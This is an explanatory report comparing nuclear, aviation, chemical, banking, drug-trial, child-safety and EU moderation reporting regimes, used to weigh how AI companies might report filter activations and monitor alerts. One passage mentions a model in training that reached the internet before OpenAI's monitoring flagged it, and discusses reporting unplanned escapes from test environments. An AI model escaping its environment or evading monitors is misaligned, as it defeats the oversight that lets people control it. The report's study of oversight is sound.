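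By June 2024, the NRC staff had drafted a *Proposed Rule* (2024) that asked the Commission to stop requiring plants to call the agency promptly about six categories of event, including discharges of emergency cooling water and valid actuations of other safety systems. Reactor shutdowns would still require a call within four hours. Plants would still report the actuations in writing, so the NRC would learn of them from those later reports or from its inspectors. Three of the six categories had no equivalent written report, including one for sending a radioactively contaminated person to a hospital.

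The NRC estimated that ending the calls would save the industry about $4 million on routine operations over 1,431 reactor-years, or roughly $2,800 per reactor per year. The savings are so small that the burden on plants is a weak argument for ending the calls. A better argument is that the NRC rarely needs to act within hours on events in these categories.

One NRC staff member formally objected that the change would make the agency less open and would in practice shift work to resident inspectors. Another suggested keeping the notices about actuations but giving plants longer than eight hours to submit them, which would have addressed the complaint about distraction and kept the public record of events. But the NRC expected longer deadlines to save little work, because plants would still have to write the notices and its staff would still have to review them.

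The draft did not become a rule. By February 2026 the NRC had merged it into a much wider overhaul of reactor regulation, according to the agency's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the overhaul helps carry out an executive order directing the NRC to focus on encouraging new nuclear power. The White House received the package for review on 17 July, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026).

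The NRC announced the proposal on 11 September 2026 and allowed 30 days for comments after its formal publication. The summary in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists updated requirements for non-emergency events but doesn't specify which notices would end. The February schedule set the proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November 2026. The proposal came out four months late, so the final rule could also be late. Plants have to keep making the calls until the final rule takes effect.

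### How well the comparison with AI filters holds

The most obvious difference is volume. The example filter produces 1,000,949 activations a day, nearly 1,800 times the number of phone notifications the NRC estimates for a year. At half an hour each, one day's activations would take about 500,000 hours to report. Even a filter that activated a thousandth as often would produce more activations in a day than the NRC expects calls in a year. The NRC can ask for a report on every listed actuation and have someone look at each one, but no regulator could do that for every blocked message on a large AI service.

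A regulator also learns more from an actuation than from an AI filter's activation. A valid actuation means that something abnormal happened inside the plant. An AI filter usually responds to what a member of the public typed, so even a correct activation doesn't necessarily mean that anything was wrong with the company's system.

Plant actuations are also easier to define and count than AI activations, because an emergency pump either starts or doesn't, and each site has only a few such systems. The number of AI activations depends on definitions and thresholds that each company sets, whereas a nuclear plant generally can't loosen the settings that shut down its reactor without the regulator's approval.

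Cost may matter as much as volume. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stands idle for a day loses almost $1 million in sales, assuming a price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Its owner already has a strong reason to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, and having to spend half an hour on the phone reporting one adds little to it. Blocking a chatbot message costs an AI company almost nothing. If the company had to report each block, the report could easily cost more than the block itself, and the cheapest way to avoid that expense would be to make the filter less sensitive.

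The comparison fits better for monitors of an AI company's own models. When a model in training reached the internet in September 2026 and OpenAI's monitoring flagged it, the abnormal event was inside the company's system, as it would be in a plant. Such alerts can also be rare enough to investigate one at a time, as with OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents. Under the nuclear approach, companies would not have to report alerts that staff provoked in planned tests, but they would have to report an unplanned escape from a test environment, even if the monitor stopped it before it did harm.

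## How do aviation and chemical plants separate recorded events from reported ones?

US nuclear plants report so few safety-system actuations that the regulator can read about each one. Airlines and chemical plants have far too many records for a regulator to do the same. They store almost everything, study most of it internally and send a small part to outsiders. AI companies have similarly large numbers of records, so these two industries may be better examples for them than nuclear power.

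### What airlines record

An airliner's crash-protected flight data recorder stores speed, height, engine power and many other measurements throughout a flight. Investigators use the data after an accident. Many airlines also routinely download and analyse similar data from a second recorder. This is called flight-data monitoring.

Software compares each flight's records with set limits and picks out exceedances, such as a landing approach that was too fast, so nobody reads the records line by line. If an airline ran 500 flights a day and 2% of its approaches exceeded a speed limit, analysts would get ten exceedances a day, most of them minor. If half came from one runway, the cause might be controllers there keeping aircraft too high for too long. The airline could raise this with the controllers without deciding whether any particular pilot had made a mistake.

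In many flight-data monitoring programmes, the analysts don't see the crew's names. A gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can identify the crew and ask them about an event that the analysts can't explain from the data. The EU requires this monitoring for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes, while in the United States it is voluntary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, generally can't use data from an approved programme to penalise pilots or airlines, except for crimes or deliberate acts.

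### The events that airlines must report

The US has a short list of incidents that aircraft operators must report immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents. A 2010 rule added five kinds of incident, including the loss of a propeller blade and the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays (NTSB, 2010). The list also includes landing an airliner on the wrong runway, according to the copy published by CustomsMobile. An operator can usually tell that one of these incidents has happened without judging how dangerous it was.

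The EU requires reports of many more events. SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* describes a duty to report occurrences that endanger an aircraft or people, or would if not corrected. *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that a second regulation lists the reportable occurrences. Staff generally have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The information also goes into a central European database. The regulation protects both the people who make reports and the people mentioned in them.

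### When a collision warning becomes a report

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners is a useful comparison for an AI filter. It tracks nearby aircraft and first warns the pilots to look for one that is getting close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots have to respond within seconds, so the question of who reads the record comes up only afterward.

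From 2010, operators had to report two groups of TCAS resolution advisories to the NTSB. The first group was advisories that pilots on an instrument flight plan had to follow to avoid a substantial risk of collision. The second was all advisories in Class A airspace, which starts at 18,000 feet and in which controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The NTSB wanted to learn whether TCAS was working properly and whether it ever issued improper advisories.

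The NTSB dropped the second group after about six years. The Federal Register's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2015) explains that these reports had been "educational" but were no longer necessary. Pilots' and airlines' associations supported the change. A regulator could similarly require a report of every alert from a new type of AI monitor for a few years, then narrow the rule once it knew what the alerts looked like.

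Under the remaining US rule, reporting depends on whether the operator thinks the risk was substantial. The EU list includes every resolution advisory, so operators don't have to make that judgement, but authorities also receive reports of some harmless encounters.

### Near misses reported to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

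The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 to fill that gap. The FAA funds it, but NASA runs it, because pilots might not confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They give every report a basic category, combine reports of the same event, and choose some for detailed analysis, which may include a phone call to the sender. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports enter the ASRS database. ASRS therefore keeps basic information about every report but publishes a full account of only a minority.

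If a report points to a hazard, analysts may send an alert to an organisation that can fix it. In one case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on closed pavement that was hard to identify in bad weather. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports.

NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates that ASRS now receives about 126,000 reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines. The contract for processing them costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report. An older article by InvestigateWest describes a staff of about ten part-time experts and quotes the system's director saying it could do more with more money.

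The example AI filter produces almost eight times as many activations in a day as ASRS receives reports in a year. Each ASRS report also contains much more information than a filter activation, because a person decided that something was worth describing. ASRS's staff could not cope with AI filter activations but could probably cope with reports from AI companies' engineers and reviewers.

The FAA offers protection to encourage people to report. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets these conditions:

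- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the pilot had no FAA violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

ASRS passes reports about crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and reports about accidents to the NTSB. It removes identifying details from other reports and destroys the originals after analysis. This makes it safer to report a mistake, but analysts can't ask the reporter new questions years later.

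### The four tiers in a chemical plant

Chemical plants also record far more than they report, because their control systems continuously store pressures, temperatures and flows. A common guide to identifying the important events is API RP 754, a recommended practice published in 2010 by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association. It followed a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before the explosion, so the US Chemical Safety Board called for indicators that better measured the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

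API RP 754 has four tiers. Tier 1 covers releases that have serious consequences, such as a death, or that involve a large amount of a dangerous substance. Tier 2 covers smaller releases. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, including demands, which are occasions when a safety system has to act. Tier 4 measures routine safety work, such as the share of inspections completed on time.

Companies that follow the practice publish yearly figures for Tiers 1 and 2, often through a trade association. Legal duties to report spills and accidents apply separately. Companies also publish a rate:

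Tier 1 rate = Tier 1 events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A refinery with three Tier 1 events in 2 million working hours would have a rate of 0.3 per 200,000 hours, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Readers can use this rate to compare sites of different sizes. They won't be able to make similar comparisons with California's counts of chatbot crisis notices, because those counts aren't adjusted for size.

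Tier 3 figures mostly stay inside the company because they are hard to compare between sites. A plant with 400 relief valves will probably record more demands than one with 40, even if it is better run.

Suppose an outdoor propane tank has a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. A propane release generally reaches the Tier 2 threshold at 50 kg within an hour and the Tier 1 threshold at 500 kg within an hour. To count in either tier, a discharge from a relief valve must also have a harmful effect, such as forcing people on the site to take shelter.

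| Event | Tier |
|---|---|
| A technician opens the valve in a planned test | None |
| Pressure exceeds the safe limit, but staff lower it before the valve opens | 3 |
| The valve opens and a flare safely burns the gas | 3 |
| The valve releases 200 kg at a safe height, with no harmful effect | 3 |
| The valve releases 200 kg and staff have to take shelter | 2 |
| The valve releases 600 kg and staff have to take shelter | 1 |
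| The valve sticks, the tank bursts and a worker dies | 1 |

The valve worked in four of the unplanned events, but only two would appear in the public figures. A rule like the one for nuclear reactors would require the plant to report all four. API RP 754 leaves the two harmless discharges to the plant's engineers, who still need to find out why the pressure rose.

A demand also counts if the pressure reaches the valve's set point and the valve fails to open. The plant can detect this because its pressure gauge is separate from the valve. An AI company often has no such independent measurement, so if a filter misses a dangerous message, there may be no record that it should have activated.

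### Do small events predict disasters?

Tier 3 counts are useful as a warning only if they are related to serious accidents. The best-known argument for such a relationship comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Later writers drew this as a pyramid, and many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

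Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the ratio. A more serious objection is that small and large accidents often have different causes. Gloves and handrails can halve the number of cuts and falls without making a tank less likely to overflow. The Texas City refinery is strong evidence for this objection, since its low injury rate was a poor indicator of its explosion risk.

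Research on the pyramid gives mixed results. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that those with more non-fatal injuries were also more likely to have a death. But Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that chance could explain much of this result, and safer airlines may also be better at reporting incidents.

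There is a better argument for counting Tier 3 demands, which doesn't depend on Heinrich's ratio:

expected failures per year = demands per year × chance that the safety system fails on each demand

If a relief valve faces two demands a year and fails on 1% of them, it will fail about once every 50 years on average. With ten demands a year, it will fail about once every ten years. The small event and the disaster both start with a rise in pressure and differ only in whether the valve works. Public evidence that Tier 3 counts predict Tier 1 accidents is still limited, partly because companies don't publish most of their Tier 3 counts.

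This argument is much weaker for AI filters. A relief valve usually opens because the pressure is high, whereas 99.9% of the example filter's activations are false positives. Counting only the activations reviewers confirmed would give a better estimate of demand than the total, but it would still leave out the dangerous messages the filter missed.

### When reports and records disagree

A rise in reports may mean that an industry has become more dangerous or that people are more willing to speak up. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA's favourable view of the 2023 increase in reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). But NASA's briefing shows that ASRS received slightly more reports in 2019 than in 2023, with a sharp drop in 2020. Much of the increase therefore probably reflected the recovery of air travel after the pandemic.

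A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In the first half of 2025, monthly reports to a scheme for charter operators fell from 210 to 146. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the season, better safety or lower participation could explain the drop. An airline can compare the reports with its flight data. If reports of fast approaches halve while the recorded number stays the same, its pilots have probably become less willing to report.

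A collision near Washington showed how much reports and automatic records can differ. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) gives the NTSB's figures for earlier events near the airport.

| Record | Average per month |
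|---|---|
| Aeroplane and helicopter within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| TCAS resolution advisories | 15 |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 |
| Reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | About 1.5 |

The broadest automatic count was about 260 times the number of reports. Not all of the unreported 99.6% were dangerous, since helicopter pilots there routinely flew near airliners they could see. But resolution advisories also outnumbered reports ten to one. The NTSB's 2015 change doesn't explain this gap, because it applied only to airspace far above the helicopters' routes.

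The written reports were still valuable because they described two problems that played a part in the collision, helicopters flying too high and the combining of two controllers' jobs. The automatic records showed how common some of these problems were. For example, 49% of helicopters on the collision route exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

The FAA already had much of this information. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and available data as part of the probable cause. According to Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident*, one FAA tool found no near-midair collisions among more than 800 incidents in Washington's airspace over three years. The industry had no standard definition of a close encounter, so a dangerous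 pattern could appear in one system but not another.

The army had even less information, with no flight-data monitoring for these helicopters and no near misses from the area in its safety system. When a helicopter set off an airliner's TCAS, the airliner's pilots got the alert, but nobody told the helicopter's operator, who might have been able to prevent the next one.

The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* reports that FAA managers ignored concerns controllers had raised, and that staff felt discouraged from reporting problems that made their facility "look bad". A legal promise not to punish people who report problems is of limited use if their managers resent the reports.

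The safety layers also performed poorly on the night of the collision. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the airliner's crew didn't get a resolution advisory because TCAS does not issue them at very low altitudes. A log of those advisories would therefore have left out the most important encounter. The controller got a separate conflict alert, but the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites an estimate that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts. The controller responded within about six seconds, but someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone key, which blocked most of his instruction to pass behind the airliner.

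The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near-midair collision or resolution advisory while the data still exists. It recommended that the army monitor flight data and survey what stops helicopter pilots from reporting. In September 2026, the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026) in *NTSB*.

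## What happened where reporting thresholds were very low?

Airlines and chemical plants keep far more records than they send to a regulator, but four other fields have come much closer to reporting everything. US banks report any transaction they find suspicious, drug companies report possible side effects during trials, online services report child sexual abuse material, and large platforms in the EU submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Each year, one office of the US drug regulator received about 18,000 reports, while the EU database takes in more than a billion records. The number of reports is a poor guide to how much trouble they caused.

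### How fines can make bank reports worthless

US banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. One covers any cash transaction over $10,000 and requires no judgement. Criminals can avoid it by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on anything they find suspicious. According to *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), the authorities left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't learn the rule and work around it.

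Takáts built a model of how banks respond to such a rule. In the model, a bank that has examined a transfer can either report it or stay silent, but a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting a harmless one.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are money laundering. (All figures here are invented.) Its staff see warning signs in 90% of the laundering transfers and 10% of the legitimate ones. If the bank reports only the transfers with warning signs, it files 1,080 reports, of which 90 are correct, a precision of 8.3%. The 8,920 unreported transfers include the other ten cases of laundering.

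Whether the bank also reports those 8,920 depends on the fine. Reporting a transfer is worthwhile for the bank if

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

If a report costs $50 and the government discovers one in ten unreported laundering transfers, the bank will report even transfers without warning signs once the fine exceeds about $446,000. It then reports all 10,000 transfers, including every case of laundering. Precision drops to 1%, which is what investigators would get by picking transfers at random, so the reports don't help them decide where to look.

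A very low fine works no better than a very high one, because it gives the bank no reason to report or even to check. As the fine increases, prosecutions rise and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue.

The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates those crimes more intensively, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery in the example doubled to one in five, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of about $223,000. Takáts therefore thought that the higher fines after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could have been a mistake. He proposed lowering fines, exempting banks with good reporting records from them for a period, or charging banks a fee for each report.

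His US evidence, which runs to 2004, fits the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SAR duties rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and 45,000 a year afterwards, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. FinCEN warned in 2005 that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But prosecutions also depend on prosecutors' budgets and priorities, so this is fairly weak evidence that the extra reports caused the decline in prosecutions.

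Evidence from Europe is mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that pressure on banks can improve reporting, at least up to a point. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, write that banks generally filed more reports, of lower quality, as countries gave them more discretion. The Netherlands was an exception, with fewer reports and better information, which they attribute partly to its legal culture.

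### Does anyone use 4.8 million bank reports?

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year, so firms still have a strong reason to report when in doubt.

FinCEN doesn't say what share of SARs investigators ever use, but about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or roughly 0.4%, named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes, including organised crime and terrorism. The share that proves useful must be higher, since other agencies use SARs too and a report can become relevant years later.

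Defenders of the system argue that unread reports are valuable as a searchable archive, and figures from IRS criminal investigators support them. Only about one in ten of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a SAR, but Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that nearly 80% had a main subject linked to one. Investigators evidently use SARs much more often to learn about someone they already suspect than to find a new suspect.

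Searching SARs for a known suspect avoids the problem in Takáts's model, where the government learns only whether the bank reported a transfer. A real SAR contains names and a written account of what happened, so an investigator can find a suspect's name among 4.8 million reports about as easily as among 400,000. Excessive reporting can therefore make SARs useless as tip-offs but does much less damage to their value as an archive.

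The archive also lets analysts study many reports together. In August 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025. Money services businesses, such as money-transfer firms, filed about 97% of them. The number of reports fell by 62% in 2025, but as with AI filters, the count alone isn't enough to tell whether smuggling declined or firms changed what they reported.

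Some of the evidence that FinCEN's archive is useful is weaker than it looks. Authorised users searched the data 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, but 61.4 million of those searches came through federal agencies' own connected systems. The total also doesn't show how many searches found anything useful. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91% called the data valuable, but FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness, since people who find the data helpful may be more likely to answer.

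An archive of this kind can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering. Even a false report that nobody reads at first can turn up in a search years later.

Regulators have begun to reduce the pressure to file. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies told banks that they needn't file a SAR just because a transaction was close to $10,000, and needn't document each decision not to file. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, a law firm's summary, notes that FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation. The 4.8 million SARs from fiscal year 2025 were filed before the October guidance, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked.

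### Urgent reports from drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to solve a similar problem by asking for better evidence. A company testing a new drug must tell the FDA about any serious, unexpected side effect suspected to come from the drug. It has 15 days to do so, or seven if the patient died. It must also tell the doctors taking part in the trials, so one weak report can waste time at many hospitals.

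A single case often can't show whether a drug caused the harm. Suppose 1,000 elderly patients take a new drug, another 1,000 take a placebo, and 20 people in each group have a heart attack. The company could send 20 urgent reports about the patients who took the drug, and each would look alarming, but comparing the groups suggests that the drug didn't raise the risk. If there had been 40 heart attacks in the drug group, the comparison would have been a serious warning, although each report would have looked much the same.

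A 2010 FDA rule asked for this kind of analysis. Before reporting an event, companies had to have evidence of a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, and to compare groups of patients where one case couldn't settle the question. One goal was to eliminate uninformative reports of individual cases, according to *Safety Reporting Meeting Presentation Slides* (2021) from CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials.

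The rule had little effect on what companies sent. FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow examined a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015 (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). More than half concerned side effects that the drug's documents already listed. Only 38 met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway. The other 22 were informative, which is 14% of the sample, plus or minus about five percentage points.

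The FDA's cancer and blood-disease office received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year from 2006 to 2014. If 14% was typical, more than 15,000 a year were uninformative. Jarow and his colleagues found that the number had risen slightly since the rule, instead of falling.

They blamed liability risks, differing national rules, and unclear thresholds for reporting a pattern across patients. A global company that must report an event in one country may find it simplest to report it everywhere. Another FDA official, Temple, told WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA* (2022) that some companies were anxious about leaving something out, but that the main difficulty was a lack of expertise. A small company may have no safety specialists to decide that an event isn't worth reporting.

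Raising the official threshold isn't enough if companies still feel safer reporting everything. It can also make each decision harder, because comparing groups of patients takes more skill than forwarding a single case. The FDA later planned to receive the reports in a digital format that software could process, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*. Software could then pick out reports of side effects already listed for a drug, which made up 54% of Jarow's sample.

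### OpenAI's reports to the child protection clearing house

AI companies already report under one of these regimes. Federal law requires US online services to tell the CyberTipline when they become aware of child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children or child sex trafficking. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and passes the information to police around the world. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them, or about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

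OpenAI's share has grown quickly.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of reports rose 79-fold in the first year, but the amount of reported content rose only 23-fold. OpenAI may have started to report items separately that it would previously have combined. Its *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that the company may file several reports about the same user or file, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. The total is therefore not a count of offenders.

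According to TechStory, OpenAI gave three reasons for the 23-fold increase: it had invested in its capacity to review and act on reports, it had added more ways to upload images, and its weekly users had roughly quadrupled. Growth in users can explain only a small part of the increase. The published figures don't separate the effects of the other two changes, but greater review capacity could have raised the total even if users behaved as before.

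By the first half of 2026, OpenAI was filing about 700 reports of abuse images a day. It made far fewer police referrals for violence, about 200 a quarter, partly because the law requires it to report abuse images but largely leaves those referrals to its own judgement.

### When police can't tell two reports apart

For a 2024 study, Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people in technology companies, law enforcement and civil society about the CyberTipline. Many interviewees considered the system enormously valuable, and the researchers note that it leads to the rescue of children. But police had more reports than they could investigate and often no way to choose among them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes two reports, each about a person who uploaded a single image. One leads nowhere and the other leads to someone who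 is still abusing a child, but an officer could not have known from the reports which to open first.

*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imaginary detective who finds eight new reports one morning. Three concern a meme that is illegal to share but users passed around as a bad joke, and closing them takes 15 minutes. Another concerns someone the detective already handled under a nearly identical username, which wastes half an hour. If the company had ticked a box marked "Potential Meme", NCMEC would have given the three meme reports low priority.

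Automatic reporting can add to this work. To spare its staff from seeing abuse, a company may compare files with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known images and report any match without opening it. But some US courts require the police to get a warrant before they open a file that nobody at the company has viewed. In the example, the detective spends hours getting a warrant to open a file that turns out to be the same meme, which the company's staff could have checked in a few seconds.

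A federal court has ruled that NCMEC counts as a government body, so if it told companies what to look for, their voluntary searches could become government searches that need a warrant. The Stanford researchers therefore suggested that another organisation publish a list of the most useful fields for companies to include in their reports, such as the IP address used for the upload, the time and the file itself.

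Some of their advice became law in 2024 with the REPORT Act, which requires companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so it is more likely to still exist when the police ask for it. The law also widened the reporting duty to include enticement and trafficking. Online platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. NCMEC considers the new total a more realistic picture of the problem.

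Hashes also help NCMEC cope with the volume. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos it received in 2025 were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in 20 years of reports. Once analysts have labelled a file, software recognises further copies, so staff can concentrate on new material, which is more likely to show a child in current danger.

### A million reports from training data

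Structured forms can also mislead people when companies fill them in poorly. In July 2025, a New York Times headline described AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. The article reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports.

Bloomberg later found out what Amazon's reports to the CyberTipline contained. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had scanned the data it used to train AI models and reported every match with a known abuse image. None of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had set its matching threshold very low to avoid missing anything, so a high percentage of the matches were false positives. The CyberTipline form had only one box for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for new AI images,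 users' requests and old photographs in training data.

In 2025, Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports, and none of Amazon's reports gave the police anything to act on. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports had left out both the file and its hash. In a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the company wouldn't have enough information to make the reports actionable.

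NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the other AI-related reports, about 330,000 in total, into several groups. In 133,000 of these reports, NCMEC couldn't tell how the user had used AI. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. Statistics based on the same form therefore greatly overstated the number of AI-generated images in one case and left out most of them in another.

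Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* blames penalties that make companies afraid to miss anything, which is Takáts's argument applied to online platforms. In its report on 2025, NCMEC named 12 companies that gave too little information to locate the offence in more than half of their reports. They included Amazon's AI division, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot service. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. It is working on a more detailed form but can't make companies fill in every field.

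### The EU's record of every moderation decision

The EU went furthest towards recording everything. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy, without personal details, to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The rate was similar in the database's first 100 days, when eight platforms submitted 353 million records, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

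Nobody has to respond to these records, so they don't create a queue. Researchers download them and use software to look for patterns. Trujillo and colleagues found, for example, that TikTok fully automated 91% of its decisions, while X reported almost no automation. But X acted on posts almost instantly, which people could hardly have done by hand. The median record from X reached the database 31 days after the decision, although the law requires platforms to submit records "without undue delay". LinkedIn usually sent its records the same day.

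The researchers could also compare the database with the totals in each platform's own reports. The two should agree, but for some platforms they differed widely. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Records in the database | Platform's own total |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
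| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |

*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) had already found some of these faults, including duplicate records and posts recorded as moderated before they were published. In July 2025 the EU introduced standard templates for the platforms' own reports, which made automatic comparison possible but didn't fix the underlying data. A database can reject a record with an empty field much more easily than one with a false entry.

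Under the new templates, platforms also report the accuracy of their automated moderation. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% on users' content and a recall of 0.15%, which would mean its systems caught about one in 670 of the items they should have. This may be a mistake, but both numbers could be true because nearly all content is harmless.

AI companies publish totals under the same law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers services including ChatGPT and its Sora video generator. If OpenAI removes a file and closes the account, it counts two actions. It also counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, so someone reading only the table might think OpenAI had suspended people it had only warned. The letter's definition of moderation could include a filter that withholds an answer, but the letter doesn't say whether OpenAI counts filter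 blocks or refusals, so its totals may not be comparable with another AI company's.

### Where volume did the most damage

| Regime | Reports | Work for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent drug-trial reports | 17,686 a year to one FDA office, 2006–2014 | Assess each case |
| CyberTipline | 21.3 million in 2025 | Sort each report and pass it on |
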